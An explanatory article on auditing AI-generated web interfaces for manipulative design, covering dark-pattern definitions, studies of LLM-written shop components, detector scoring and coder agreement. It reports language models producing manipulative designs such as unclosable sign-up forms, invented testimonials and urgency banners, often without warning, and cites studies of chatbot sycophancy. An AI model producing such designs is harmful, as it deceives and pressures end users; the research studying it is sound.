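# Automated auditing of AI-generated user interfaces for manipulative design

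## What is manipulative interface design, and what does it mean to audit for it?

Manipulative interface design means arranging a website or app so that it steers, pressures, misleads or traps users against their interests. Language models now write many interfaces, some of which are manipulative. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write the parts of an online shop. One result was a membership sign-up form that appears after a shopper adds items to the cart. The form has no close button, so a shopper who only wants to pay has to join or abandon the page.

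The prompt told the model to act as an expert web developer and to make the component (one part of a page, such as a form or a banner) resemble a real shop. Some versions added business goals or usability rules, but none specified how people would use the component. Although no version asked for manipulative design, 55.8% of the 1,080 components in the main audit contained at least one manipulative design. *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) had already reported unrequested deceptive designs in whole websites that ChatGPT wrote.

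A language model writes the code for a web page as it writes any other text, by predicting it piece by piece. The code consists of HTML, which contains the words and structure, and CSS, which sets colour, size and position. A browser turns that code into the page a person sees.

Manipulation in chatbot conversations is studied separately. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had other models judge the replies for six kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy (bending the truth to suit the user's views) and trying to retain the user by posing as a friend. *AI Watchdog* (2026) presents a tool that classifies the messages in a conversation. Both examine messages rather than buttons, default settings or layouts. They can also share terms with interface research but use them differently. In *DarkBench*, "sneaking" means that a chatbot changes the meaning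 of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, whereas on a web page it usually means a cost that is hidden or revealed late.

### From a list of tricks to an ontology

Harry Brignull, a designer, introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010 on a website that collected them. He described them as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying something or signing up. A dark pattern is a named, recurring type of manipulative design, such as the hidden fee or the pre-ticked box.

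Many researchers now prefer the term "deceptive design". *Theorizing Deception* (2024) gives two reasons: "dark" is less accurate, and it is also a common word for skin tone. Brignull has renamed the site accordingly. But a definition based on deception would exclude the sign-up form, which coerces users without containing anything false.

Older definitions have the same trouble. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compares 19 of them, from academic papers, regulators and legislation, and finds no consistent concept behind them. Eight require that the designer intended the effect, while another eight don't mention the designer's role. Some definitions describe dark patterns as tricks, but the lists that follow include designs that trick nobody, such as forced registration, where the demand is in plain view.

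In *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) collected 262 pattern names from Brignull's site, academic papers and regulators' reports, merged those that meant the same thing and sorted the resulting patterns into three levels. Their definition of dark patterns covers design choices that "subvert, impair, or distort" a person's ability to make free and informed choices, whatever the designer intended.

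The Gray ontology has five general strategies at the top, 25 meso-level patterns below them, and 35 low-level patterns at the bottom. Each meso-level pattern defeats some expectation that users have, and each low-level pattern is a concrete device in the interface. For example, obstruction is a strategy, "adding steps" is a meso-level pattern within it, and the privacy maze is a low-level pattern within "adding steps". A privacy maze spreads information or controls over so many pages that the user cannot easily find them. Gray and colleagues expect software to detect patterns mainly at the low level, where the definitions refer to something in the interface. They suggest that policy and legislation may aim at the upper two levels.

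Chen and colleagues labelled their AI-written components with this ontology and found all five strategies:

- Interface interference favours one choice through layout, colour, wording or hidden information. One sign-up form collected names and email addresses without explaining how the shop would use or protect them.
- Forced action makes the user do something extra before going on. The form with no close button is a case of it, and so is a cancellation page that offers only "Pause Membership".
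- Social engineering plays on common biases and on the wish to follow social norms. One cancellation page warned that members who left might not get their promotional price back if they rejoined.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the decision. A product list displayed high ratings but not the number of reviews behind them.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. One shopping cart had no control for removing an item or reducing a quantity.

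The categories overlap. Chen and colleagues added a low-level pattern under obstruction called "no way back", for overlays that offer no exit. A sign-up form without a close button fits this pattern about as well as it fits forced registration, a type of forced action. If a detector labels the form "obstruction" and the human coders labeled it "forced action", the detector may be marked wrong even though it found the right defect.

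### Why the concept resists measurement

Intent is not visible in an interface. When an AI writes the page, it is also unclear whose intent would count, because the person who typed the request may have wanted an ordinary form, and the model has no sales target unless the prompt supplies one. An audit of AI output therefore almost has to define manipulative design without referring to intent.

The user's expectation takes its place, for instance that an action will be as easy to reverse as it was to take. This mostly shifts the difficulty, because somebody has to decide what users may expect. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes a tighter test, in which a design is dark if it lacks a standard function of a familiar feature and the gap benefits the owner at the user's expense. The sign-up form would fail, assuming that the standard functions of an overlay include a way to dismiss it. But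 the test needs a catalogue of standard functions, and two organisations may write different ones.

Whether a design counts as manipulative can also depend on its context. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) studied the web portals through which Californians can ask data brokers for the information held on them. A demand for proof of identity may be a necessary safeguard in one portal and a disproportionate barrier in another. Their coders asked whether a design violated reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity and, if so, how it obstructed the user. Sun and colleagues do not assume that every borderline case has a yes-or-no answer.

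An auditor's definition of a dark pattern can greatly change the count. In the Gray ontology, a low-stock message such as "only 3 left in stock" is a dark pattern when the claim is false or misleading. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), which reports a crawl of about 11,000 human-made shopping websites, counts every low-stock message as a dark pattern and then checks separately for false ones. The crawl found 632 such messages, and the researchers could confirm that 17 were deceptive. The true number of false ones is probably higher, since they set aside every site where the stock figure stayed the same between visits.

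Philosophers distinguish ordinary persuasion, an open appeal to a person's judgement, from coercion, which uses force or threats, and from manipulation, which subverts the decision itself. Behavioural economists make a related distinction between a nudge, which steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise, and sludge, which is excessive or unjustified friction. An auditor cannot make any of these distinctions from a colour value. When Chen and colleagues told models to follow usability rules such as high visibility, several of the resulting sales banners used vivid gradients for the sake of visibility. A bright button helps a shopper find the checkout and may also hurry the purchase. Some critics dismiss research on dark patterns as a complaint about pushy but normal selling. That criticism has some force when applied to a coloured button, but very little when applied to a form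 that nobody can close.

Regulators have yet another threshold. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine practitioners in and around regulation in the European Union. These practitioners need solid evidence that a design breaks a legal provision, and a match with a researcher's catalogue of dark patterns does not provide it. Some dark patterns are also likely violations. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, so a detector that finds one on a consent form has found a likely violation. A guilt-inducing "no thanks" button is also a dark pattern, but detecting one does not establish that the design is illegal.

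### What an auditor can inspect

Auditing an interface means collecting evidence from it, comparing that evidence with written definitions and recording the matches in a form that someone else can check. The evidence may include the source code, the rendered screenshot, the sequence of steps and the designer's stated reasons. The examples below for the first three come from the human-made shops in *Dark Patterns at Scale*.

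A page's source code can expose false claims that a screenshot would not reveal. Some shops told visitors how many people were "currently viewing" a product, but the source code showed that a random number generator produced the figure. By reading source code, the researchers confirmed 29 deceptive activity messages on 20 sites. They left out messages generated on a shop's server because they had little means of telling whether those were true.

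A screenshot shows how the code looks once a browser has drawn it. One shop greyed out the option to decline marketing, so it looked disabled even though it worked. A program that reads only the text would miss this, because the option's wording is normal. The crawl had the same limitation, because its clustering step grouped text and ignored style. The team noticed visual tricks only while examining pages for their wording, so their count of 25 is presumably much too low.

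Other patterns appear only across several steps. A florist's site disclosed a "Care & Handling" charge of $2.99 on the last step before the order, and an auditor would have to compare that page with the product page to see that the charge had been disclosed late. Some patterns appear only on repeat visits. The crawler returned to sites with countdown timers every four hours for five days, and 157 of the 393 timers, each a plausible deadline in a single screenshot, restarted or ran out while the offer stayed valid. Sun and colleagues base what they call interaction-level auditing on this kind of evidence. The auditor goes through the whole process, recording pages, text and required fields, and only then assigns labels.

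An outside auditor rarely gets to read the reasons behind a human-made site's design, but can ask a language model to give reasons for its own. Chen and colleagues first judged components by appearance alone, but after the first 30 they found that this was not enough, since the same colour or layout could be harmless or strategic. They then had each model describe how its component looked and why, what would trigger it, and what users could do with it. Judging the sign-up form at the start of this section depends on the answer about the trigger. The missing close button is visible in the rendered form, but only the model's answer shows that the form appears after the shopper has filled the cart. Other answers gave creating urgency and boosting sales as reasons for red buttons, which makes the purpose of the colour much clearer.

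This evidence deserves caution because a model's explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the code came about. Chen and colleagues also excluded JavaScript, the language that gives web pages most of their behaviour, to keep the labelling manageable. The trigger therefore exists nowhere in the code, and part of the label applies to a page that the model described but did not build. They suspect that their questions are the reason they found so much forced registration and emotive colour where earlier work had not. The questions may have improved detection, or asking them may have partly produced the result.

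### How to score a detector

A detector is any automated system that labels an interface as containing or not containing given dark patterns. To score one, researchers compare its output with labels they treat as correct, known as the ground truth. (The name is generous. The labels usually come from people, who disagree, and careful studies report how far they agree after correcting for chance.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector examines 200 components and that 80 of them contain a certain pattern:

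| | Contains the pattern | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 105 | 125 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 60 out of 75, or 80%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, 60 out of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of clean cases that it does not flag, 105 out of 120, or 87.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 / (0.80 + 0.75), or about 0.77. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 does not count the 105 clean components that the detector correctly left unflagged.

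Precision depends heavily on how common the pattern is. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall and specificity, checks 2,000 components, of which 80 again contain the pattern. It still catches 60 of them, but it now also flags 240 of the 1,920 clean components. Precision drops from 80% to 20%, and F1 falls to about 0.32. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would hide this problem, because a program that never flagged anything would score 96% on these components.

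## How often do AI-written interfaces contain manipulative design?

The rate depends a good deal on the prompt. Two research groups have counted manipulative designs, or dark patterns, in AI-written interfaces for online shops. When the prompt included no sales goal, one study found dark patterns in 30% of whole pages, and the other found them in 52.5% of individual components. The rate rose in both studies when people asked for more sales or sign-ups, and in one of them every page contained dark patterns.

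### Shop pages written with ChatGPT

Krauß and colleagues recruited 20 people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and asked them to help an invented company that sells well-known sneaker brands and one model of its own, "The Schu". Ten participants had ChatGPT write a product overview, and ten had it write a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT twice more for a version that would sell more of The Schu or bring in more subscribers. Participants used the free service, which ran GPT-4o and switched to a smaller model once a user reached the usage limit.

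The researchers wanted the design decisions to come from ChatGPT, so they accepted only neutral prompts. These could not name an element such as a button, ask for an operation such as "enlarge", or contain a word such as "force". They could still state a business goal. For example, one participant asked for changes that would make people "more tempted to sign up". The researchers collected 50 sessions and discarded 30, some because they broke these rules and others because they had missing files or showed signs of a bot.

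Three of the researchers coded the first and last page of each remaining session with the Gray ontology. Only 6 of the 20 first pages contained a dark pattern, in each case a form of interface interference, such as a moving banner for The Schu. All 20 final pages contained at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The final product pages averaged six and the final sign-up pages three.

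The finding that every page contained a dark pattern therefore applies to pages that somebody had twice asked ChatGPT to make more effective. The study has no comparison group that asked for two revisions without a sales goal, so it cannot separate the effect of the goal from the effect of adding more to the page. But the situation is realistic enough, because small businesses ask for more sales, probably more than once.

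The final pages contained 101 dark patterns. The most common were discounts (18) and visual prominence (17), which means making one option stand out through size, colour or movement. Testimonials and limited-time messages followed with 11 each, then low-stock messages (7) and claims of high demand (6). A few pages had pre-ticked boxes or a decline option worded to make the customer feel guilty. The shop was fictitious, so ChatGPT made up the reviews, stock levels and sales figures.

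Some of these labels are open to dispute. The researchers added four types of pattern to the ontology that they concede are arguable, including the "(fake) discount" and placing a product first on the page. A discount in a mock-up becomes an ordinary discount if the shop honours it, and there is little sinister about a shop listing its own shoe first. Excluding these four types leaves 71 of the 101 patterns. The invented testimonials are harder to excuse, since Krauß and colleagues point out that fake reviews break both European law and OpenAI's usage policies.

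ChatGPT often explained its changes in terms of persuasion. One reply described the use of "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof", and another reported that the competing shoes were now "slightly smaller and less prominent". The replies thus linked design choices to their expected effect on customers, but almost never mentioned that this effect could be harmful. In 16 of the 20 sessions, the researchers found nothing resembling a warning. The only real caution was about ChatGPT's own suggestion to tick the newsletter box in advance, which it said "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". Three other replies hinted that some content was a placeholder, for instance by suggesting loyalty points "even if imaginary for now".

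Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the result, and the two who were dissatisfied complained about the look of the page or about things that didn't work. Nine participants rated the morality of the design positively, five neutrally and six negatively. Four of those six objected to fake reviews or to pressure on the customer. One participant gave a positive rating while noting that the page "invents fake reviews". Seventeen participants held the person who wrote the prompts, in this case themselves, responsible for any consequences. Krauß and colleagues suspect that participants were less concerned because the shop was fictional, and their questions did not ask participants to imagine real customers.

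To see whether other models behaved similarly, the researchers ran the prompts from five sessions through Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini's final pages contained zero to two dark patterns, Claude's two to six, and ChatGPT's one to nine. These counts are weak evidence for ranking the models, since Gemini sometimes described changes without making them. The researchers had also picked three of the five sessions because ChatGPT's pages had the most patterns there, which biased the comparison against ChatGPT. Claude gave the only explicit warning about ethics and legal compliance, and it accompanied a page for which Claude had just written "several aggressive tactics".

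### The audit of 1,080 components

Twenty sessions are too few to show which parts of a shop are most affected, or how much the wording of a prompt matters. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, sent fixed prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and CodeLlama. Designers reviewed screenshots of the 312 components in this first audit and found a dark pattern in 115 of the components (37%). Newsletter sign-ups had the highest rate, at 92%. Neither the choice of model nor the interests named in the prompt made a statistically significant difference.

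The group's main audit, *Deception at Scale*, was more than three times as large. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 each write 15 types of shop component under three versions of the prompt, six times per version, for a total of 1,080 components. This time the coders also had the models' stated reasons. They found at least one dark pattern in 603 components (55.8%) and two or more in about 330 (30.6%).

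The three versions of the prompt differed in whose interests they stressed. The baseline named nobody's. The business version added aims such as larger orders and returning visitors, and the user version added usability principles such as efficient tasks and clearly visible functions. Each version produced 360 components:

| Prompt | Components with a dark pattern | Share | Dark patterns in total |
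|---|---|---|---|
| User interests | 168 | 46.7% | 263 |
| Baseline | 189 | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business interests | 246 | 68.3% | 504 |

The baseline rate of 52.5% is the most relevant figure for a developer who just asks for a component, because a third of the components counted in the overall rate of 55.8% were written to a sales brief.

The business prompt raised the rate well beyond what chance would explain. The user prompt lowered it by about six percentage points, which may be due to chance (p = 0.12). The total number of dark patterns rose even more under the business prompt, by 71% over the baseline. Of the 210 additional patterns, 175 were interface interference and 31 were social engineering, so the models mostly responded to a sales goal by making colour, layout and wording more manipulative, and added few features that trap users.

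Part of that increase could come from the labelling. The coders read each model's reasons, which are more likely to mention larger orders when the prompt does, and this would make the same button look more manipulative. In the 2025 audit, where the coders had only screenshots, the company-interest prompt produced a rate of 40.4% against a baseline of 36.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That audit had only 104 components per prompt and worded its prompts differently, so it doesn't settle whether the labelling contributed. Relabelling the business components without their explanations would be a simple test. Krauß and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of the effect is real, because the added timers, testimonials and pop-ups in that study were visible on the page.

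Differences between the models were smaller. DeepSeek-V3 produced dark patterns in 46.3% of its components, GPT-4.1 in 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta in 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.7%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only DeepSeek's differences from Grok and Gemini were significant. The types of dark pattern also varied somewhat between models. Obstruction appeared once in GPT-4.1's components, 7 times in Gemini's, 14 times in DeepSeek's and 15 times in Grok's, and DeepSeek used far less social engineering than the rest. Chen and colleagues note that Grok and Gemini, which had the highest rates, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They suggest that reasoning may help a model produce more sophisticated deception. Two models are weak evidence for this, especially since neither differed significantly from GPT-4.1.

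The type of component mattered far more than the model. Chen and colleagues state the rates for the six types at the extremes. The other nine can be worked out from the significance tests in their appendix, which compare every pair of types, and with these the total comes to 603 as it should. There were 72 components of each type:

| Component | With a dark pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deal banner | 72 | 100% |
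| Membership sign-up | 69 | 95.8% |
| Membership cancellation | 59 | 81.9% |
| Account creation | 59 | 81.9% |
| Account sign-in | 55 | 76.4% |
| Product item | 52 | 72.2% |
| Featured products | 50 | 69.4% |
| User ratings | 45 | 62.5% |
| Product list | 44 | 61.1% |
| Shopping cart | 37 | 51.4% |
| Category navigation | 21 | 29.2% |
| Shipping | 16 | 22.2% |
| Filter panel | 15 | 20.8% |
| Order tracking | 5 | 6.9% |
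| Search panel | 4 | 5.6% |

Because the rates vary so much, the average is of little use by itself. A sample with more banners and fewer search panels would have produced a higher figure from the same models. The order of the list makes sense, since a shop has most to gain from deals, memberships and accounts, and little to gain from confusing a customer tracking a parcel. The strategies also varied by component. Forced action was concentrated in the account and membership forms. Social engineering was common in deal banners and cancellation pages, and obstruction was common in carts, shipping and account forms. Interface interference appeared almost everywhere.

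A shop has many components, so the chance that it contains a dark pattern is higher than the rate per component. A shop with one component of each type, all written under the baseline prompt, would on average have dark patterns in about eight of its 15 components. It would almost certainly have at least one dark pattern, because every deal banner in the audit contained one.

Interface interference accounts for 671 of the 1,061 dark patterns in the audit. Of those, 226 are "colour psychology", the use of colour to prompt a feeling or an action, and another 114 are hidden information, such as a sign-up form without a privacy notice. The colour cases are the most open to dispute and depend most on the model's explanation. Even if each was the only dark pattern in its component, rejecting all 226 would leave 377 components (34.9%) with dark patterns. That is close to the 37% that the designers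 found from screenshots alone in the 2025 audit, but the match may be a coincidence because the two audits used different models, components and categories. For the same reasons, the rise from 37% to 55.8% between the audits is not evidence that newer models are more manipulative.

### Are AI-written shops worse than human-made ones?

Chen and colleagues compared the mix of strategies in their AI-written components with the mix in human-made shops reported in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, the 2019 crawl. Interface interference made up 63.2% of the dark patterns in the AI-written components and only 5.6% of those in the human-made shops. The AI-written components also had relatively more forced action and less social engineering. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models tend to rely on attention-grabbing elements that human designers use more selectively.

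The crawl, however, ignored style and colour, so it would have missed most of what Chen and colleagues' coders labelled as interface interference. It recorded 1,818 dark patterns, of which 5.6%, or about 102, were interface interference. For that share to reach 63.2% with everything else unchanged, the crawl would have to have missed roughly 2,850 cases, or about one for every four of the 11,000 or so shops. A coder who counted emotive colours and oversized buttons would quite possibly find that many, so the difference in method could account for the whole gap.

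The comparison is also skewed in the other direction. Low-stock messages and countdown timers make up more than half of the crawl's total. A working shop has stock to report and JavaScript to run a timer, whereas Chen and colleagues' components had no JavaScript, and most of them had no obvious place for a stock message. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about testimonials, which never appeared in their components but do appear in the crawl and in Krauß and colleagues' pages.

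Those ChatGPT pages are a useful check because people coded their colour and layout as well as their text. On the final pages, social engineering accounted for 57 of the 101 dark patterns and interface interference for 30. Chen and colleagues cite this study as finding that interface interference was the most common strategy. That strategy does include the most frequent single pattern, visual prominence, if the first pages are counted, but social engineering has the higher total. The participants had asked for more sales, which may have favoured discounts and urgency. Still, whole pages that a model writes with working scripts look more like the human-made shops in the crawl than the isolated components do.

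The overall rates can't be compared directly. The crawl found dark patterns on 11.1% of shops, and the audit found them in 55.8% of components, but the crawl's figure is reported as a lower bound, partly because it covers only a sample of product pages from each shop. To find out whether AI-written shops are worse, the same coders would have to label human-made and AI-written components by the same rules, ideally without knowing which was which. Neither study did this, so the evidence shows that manipulative design is common in AI-written shops, but not that it is more common there than in human-made ones.

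*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a detector for generated pages, offers two explanations for manipulative design in those pages. Models learn from web data in which manipulative designs are common, so they can reproduce one as an ordinary convention. Many models also write code without seeing the page it produces, so they cannot detect low contrast or a poor visual hierarchy. The differences between component types fit the first explanation well, because deal banners on real sites usually try to hurry people. A model's inability to see the page might explain an option that is accidentally hard to read, but not a red button whose stated purpose is to create urgency. Neither study tested these explanations, which would require changing what a model learns from or letting it view its own pages.

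### Newer models and whole applications

The developers of all four models in the main audit have since released newer ones, so the rates above describe older models. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no completed audit of manipulative design in the output of current models, in whole AI-written applications, or in the output of tools that build an app from a description. Rates for newer models might be lower if they follow usability instructions more faithfully, or higher if they write more persuasive banners.

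Whole applications might well give different results. An isolated component can't contain a dark pattern that spans several pages, such as a cancellation process that takes longer than signing up. Other patterns need JavaScript, and Krauß and colleagues' ChatGPT pages included several of these, including pop-ups that appeared when a visitor moved the mouse to close the tab. But some of the audit's findings might disappear in a complete site. A cart without a remove button is a serious defect if it is the customer's only view of the order, but less serious if the next page has that button. Nobody has tested other kinds of site on this scale. Banking, games and social media have different goals, so the rates for shops do not apply to them.

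*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), the nearest recent work, tests whether people with disabilities can use whole sites written by coding agents, which are language models that create and edit a software project's files. It does not measure manipulative design. The researchers searched GitHub for existing websites with traces of AI authorship, asked eight experts to settle on representative projects, and had agents build versions of a course platform, a meal planner and a data-visualisation site. An audit of manipulative design could use almost the same method, but it would need projects in which the site's owner has something to gain from the user.

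*Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (Lin, 2026) describes a plan for such an audit but has no results yet. The audit would cover the coding tool Cursor, the interface generator v0 and the site builder Framer AI. Each tool would produce 50 designs for each of four kinds of prompt, or 600 designs in total. The prompts range from neutral requests to an openly hostile request for a cancellation flow that is as difficult as possible. Lin would also weight each dark pattern by its likely harm, so that an item secretly added to the cart counts five times as much as a guilt-inducing decline button. The two existing studies count every dark pattern equally, whether it is a vivid sale banner or a membership form that the customer cannot close.

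## How do human coders label manipulative design, and how far do they agree?

The finding that 55.8% of AI-written shop components contain manipulative design rests on the judgement of four people with backgrounds in interaction design. Researchers can't measure manipulation directly, so they have people label a sample of interfaces and check how far they agree. Researchers also use this kind of label to train and score detectors, so any weakness in the labelling process affects the detectors too.

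### From a taxonomy to a set of labels

Chen and colleagues used a fairly typical protocol. They took their list of possible labels from a taxonomy, the Gray ontology. All four coders read it and labelled a pilot set of 30 components, giving each one zero or more low-level patterns. They compared their answers in two one-hour online sessions, resolved their disagreements, and then wrote a handbook with more precise criteria.

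A coding handbook replaces vague definitions with criteria that coders can check. *Mitigating Deceptive Design* (Koçyiğit, 2026), a doctoral thesis on detecting dark patterns in human-made interfaces, gives several examples. The ontology describes "choice overload" as offering too many options to compare. Koçyiğit's coders never apply this label to fewer than four options, and they apply it to more than four if no single control covers them all. The rule doesn't cover exactly four. An "immortal account" is one that is difficult or impossible to delete. Because a single screenshot can't show how difficult deletion is, the coders use this label only when the page states that the company will keep the data after deletion. Rules like these make labelling more consistent, but they set some arbitrary thresholds and miss some cases.

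Chen and colleagues' coders then labelled the components independently, in six rounds. The first author labelled every round and the other three coders took turns in pairs, so each component apparently had three coders. After two rounds, they found a high level of disagreement. Some patterns were easy to agree on, but others depended on details such as the size of a component or how users could interact with it. The coders went back to the disputed components, revised the definitions and then labelled the rest.

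To settle the remaining disputes, they kept a pattern only if at least two coders had marked it in the same component. This rule removes one coder's idiosyncrasies, but also real cases that only one coder noticed. *AI Watchdog* provides data on this trade-off, though for chatbot messages rather than interfaces. Its test conversations came from a script, and 51 of the 150 sampled messages were supposed to contain a dark pattern. Two coders each found 45 of the 51, but only 40 of these were the same. The agreement figures imply that each coder also flagged two neutral messages, with no overlap. Requiring both coders to agree would miss 11 cases and produce no false alarms, while accepting a flag from either coder would miss one case and produce four false alarms.

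The better rule depends on the purpose. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of human-made AI companion apps, assigned several coders to each app to cover more of a complex interface. Each pair then met to merge their findings, and "full agreement was not the goal". A researcher who wants a defensible minimum count has more reason to require two votes, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Cohen's kappa

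Raw agreement is the share of items to which two coders give the same label. It flatters them, because some labels would match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders decide whether each of 100 components contains manipulative design:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 35 | 45 |
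| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 components. Now imagine that they had given out "yes" and "no" at the same rates without looking at the components. Both would have said yes 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of the time, and both would have said no 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5% of the time, so they would have agreed on 50% by chance. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

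κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose the same coders now look for a rare pattern:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Raw agreement rises to 90%. But each coder says no 93% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. At least one coder says yes to 12 components, and both say yes to only two of them.

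Kappa depends on how common the pattern is as well as on how well the coders agree. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show this with two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs. The vets agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly every eye. When the researchers kept the seven disagreements but altered the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, kappa rose to 0.77. They caution against comparing kappas between a study where the condition is rare and one where it is common, and they call the usual cut-offs for "slight" or "substantial" agreement somewhat arbitrary.

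They also describe two supplementary figures. Positive agreement is twice the number of joint yeses divided by all the yeses the two coders gave, and negative agreement is the same calculation for noes. In the second table these are 4/14 (29%) and 176/186 (95%), so the coders agree well on which components are clean but poorly on which contain the pattern. Dark-pattern studies would be much easier to interpret if they reported both figures for each pattern.

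Average agreement can hide large differences between patterns. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers looked for dark patterns in 24 texts by an AI writing assistant. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, averaged 0.387, but it ranged from 0.630 for the clearest pattern to 0.111 for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the low agreement on sycophancy to coders often noticing it but disagreeing on how much was "excessive". That is plausible, and coders of interfaces face the same problem when they judge whether a button is too prominent. Sycophancy was also very common in these texts, which may also have lowered kappa, since kappa tends to be low for very common or rare labels.

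### Two coders and 100 data brokers

Sun and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on their labels of human-made privacy portals. One person in California went through the request process at 100 data brokers, using their own personal data and stopping before the final submission. They recorded the screen, saved screenshots of each page and commented aloud on what they saw. Two coders then reviewed the recordings and notes. When a portal failed the test of reasonable expectations, the coders labelled it by the main way it impeded the user. For every label, they wrote down the navigation path, the exact text or element involved and a reason.

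One of their examples shows how fine the distinctions are. A privacy policy tells consumers to send a request "via email or webform" but lists no email address, and the only working link is labelled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The missing address counts as either conflicting or hidden information, depending on whether it appears elsewhere in the document. The link counts as either information without context or "feedforward ambiguity" (a choice whose result the user can't predict), depending on whether the next page explains that it also handles access requests. Two coders could agree that the design misleads people and still choose different labels.

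On the first 20 brokers, kappa was 0.519. The coders discussed their disagreements, clarified the boundary cases and independently labelled another 20, where kappa rose to 0.737. They resolved the remaining disagreements in these 40 by discussion, and one of them labelled the other 60 alone. The 40 shared brokers included all 14 patterns found in the full sample, so both coders had practised on each pattern. Six of the 14 appeared fewer than 20 times in the 100 brokers, and Sun and colleagues excluded them when they later tested a browser agent against these labels.

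The improvement in agreement from 0.519 to 0.737 is encouraging, but each figure comes from only 20 brokers, and the second group may have been easier to label. Both coders also worked from the same recordings and notes of one person's visit, so their agreement doesn't show whether a second visitor would have taken the same path or noticed the same obstacles. One coder alone assigned 60% of the final labels, so any drift in that coder's standards would go undetected.

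Studies often rely mostly on one coder because labelling is slow. In *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026), a study of cookie banners on human-made sites, the lead researcher labelled 500 sites and a second researcher checked a random 50. Relying mostly on one coder may be less of a problem for cookie banners, which are relatively simple, than for a request process that spans several pages.

Some datasets have higher kappas. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) reports an average of 0.85 between pairs of experts who labelled privacy-related dark patterns on 418 web pages. *Don't Click That* (2026) reports 0.89 for the type of deception and 0.84 for the broader category, with three coders per sample and a senior coder to settle disagreements. These labels are not necessarily better than those of Sun and colleagues, because the 418 pages were fairly evenly divided between clean and manipulative,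 which favours a high kappa. The dataset in *Don't Click That* includes synthetic cases, which a program made by inserting known dark-pattern templates into harmless pages, and coders probably find a template easier to recognise than a confusing privacy policy.

### Krippendorff's alpha for sets of labels

Cohen's kappa compares one label per item from each of two coders. A shop component may need several labels at once, and Chen and colleagues had more than two coders, so they used Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement between coders with the disagreement expected if their answers were shuffled at random:

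α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For sets of labels, alpha needs a measure of how far apart two sets are. Chen and colleagues used Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of labels the two sets share, divided by the number of different labels in both sets together. Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Here is an invented example with two coders and four components:

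| Component | Coder A | Coder B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up form | Forced registration | Forced registration | 0 |
| Deal banner | Colour psychology, hidden information | Colour psychology | 0.5 |
| Product item | Colour psychology | Colour psychology | 0 |
| Search panel | None | None | 0 |

For the deal banner, the coders share one label out of two, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. For the search panel, the formula would divide zero by zero, but the usual convention is to treat two empty sets as identical. The average observed distance is 0.5/4 = 0.125. The expected distance is the average over all 28 possible pairs of the eight sets, about 0.77. Alpha is then 1 − 0.125/0.77, or about 0.84.

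This is close to the average of 0.82 that Chen and colleagues report across their six rounds. Their figure means that the coders' sets differed by about 18% as much as randomly paired sets would, not that the coders agreed on 82% of components. The average includes the first two rounds, in which disagreement was initially high. Either the coders relabelled those rounds after their discussion, in which case part of the agreement is not independent, or the later rounds scored well above 0.82.

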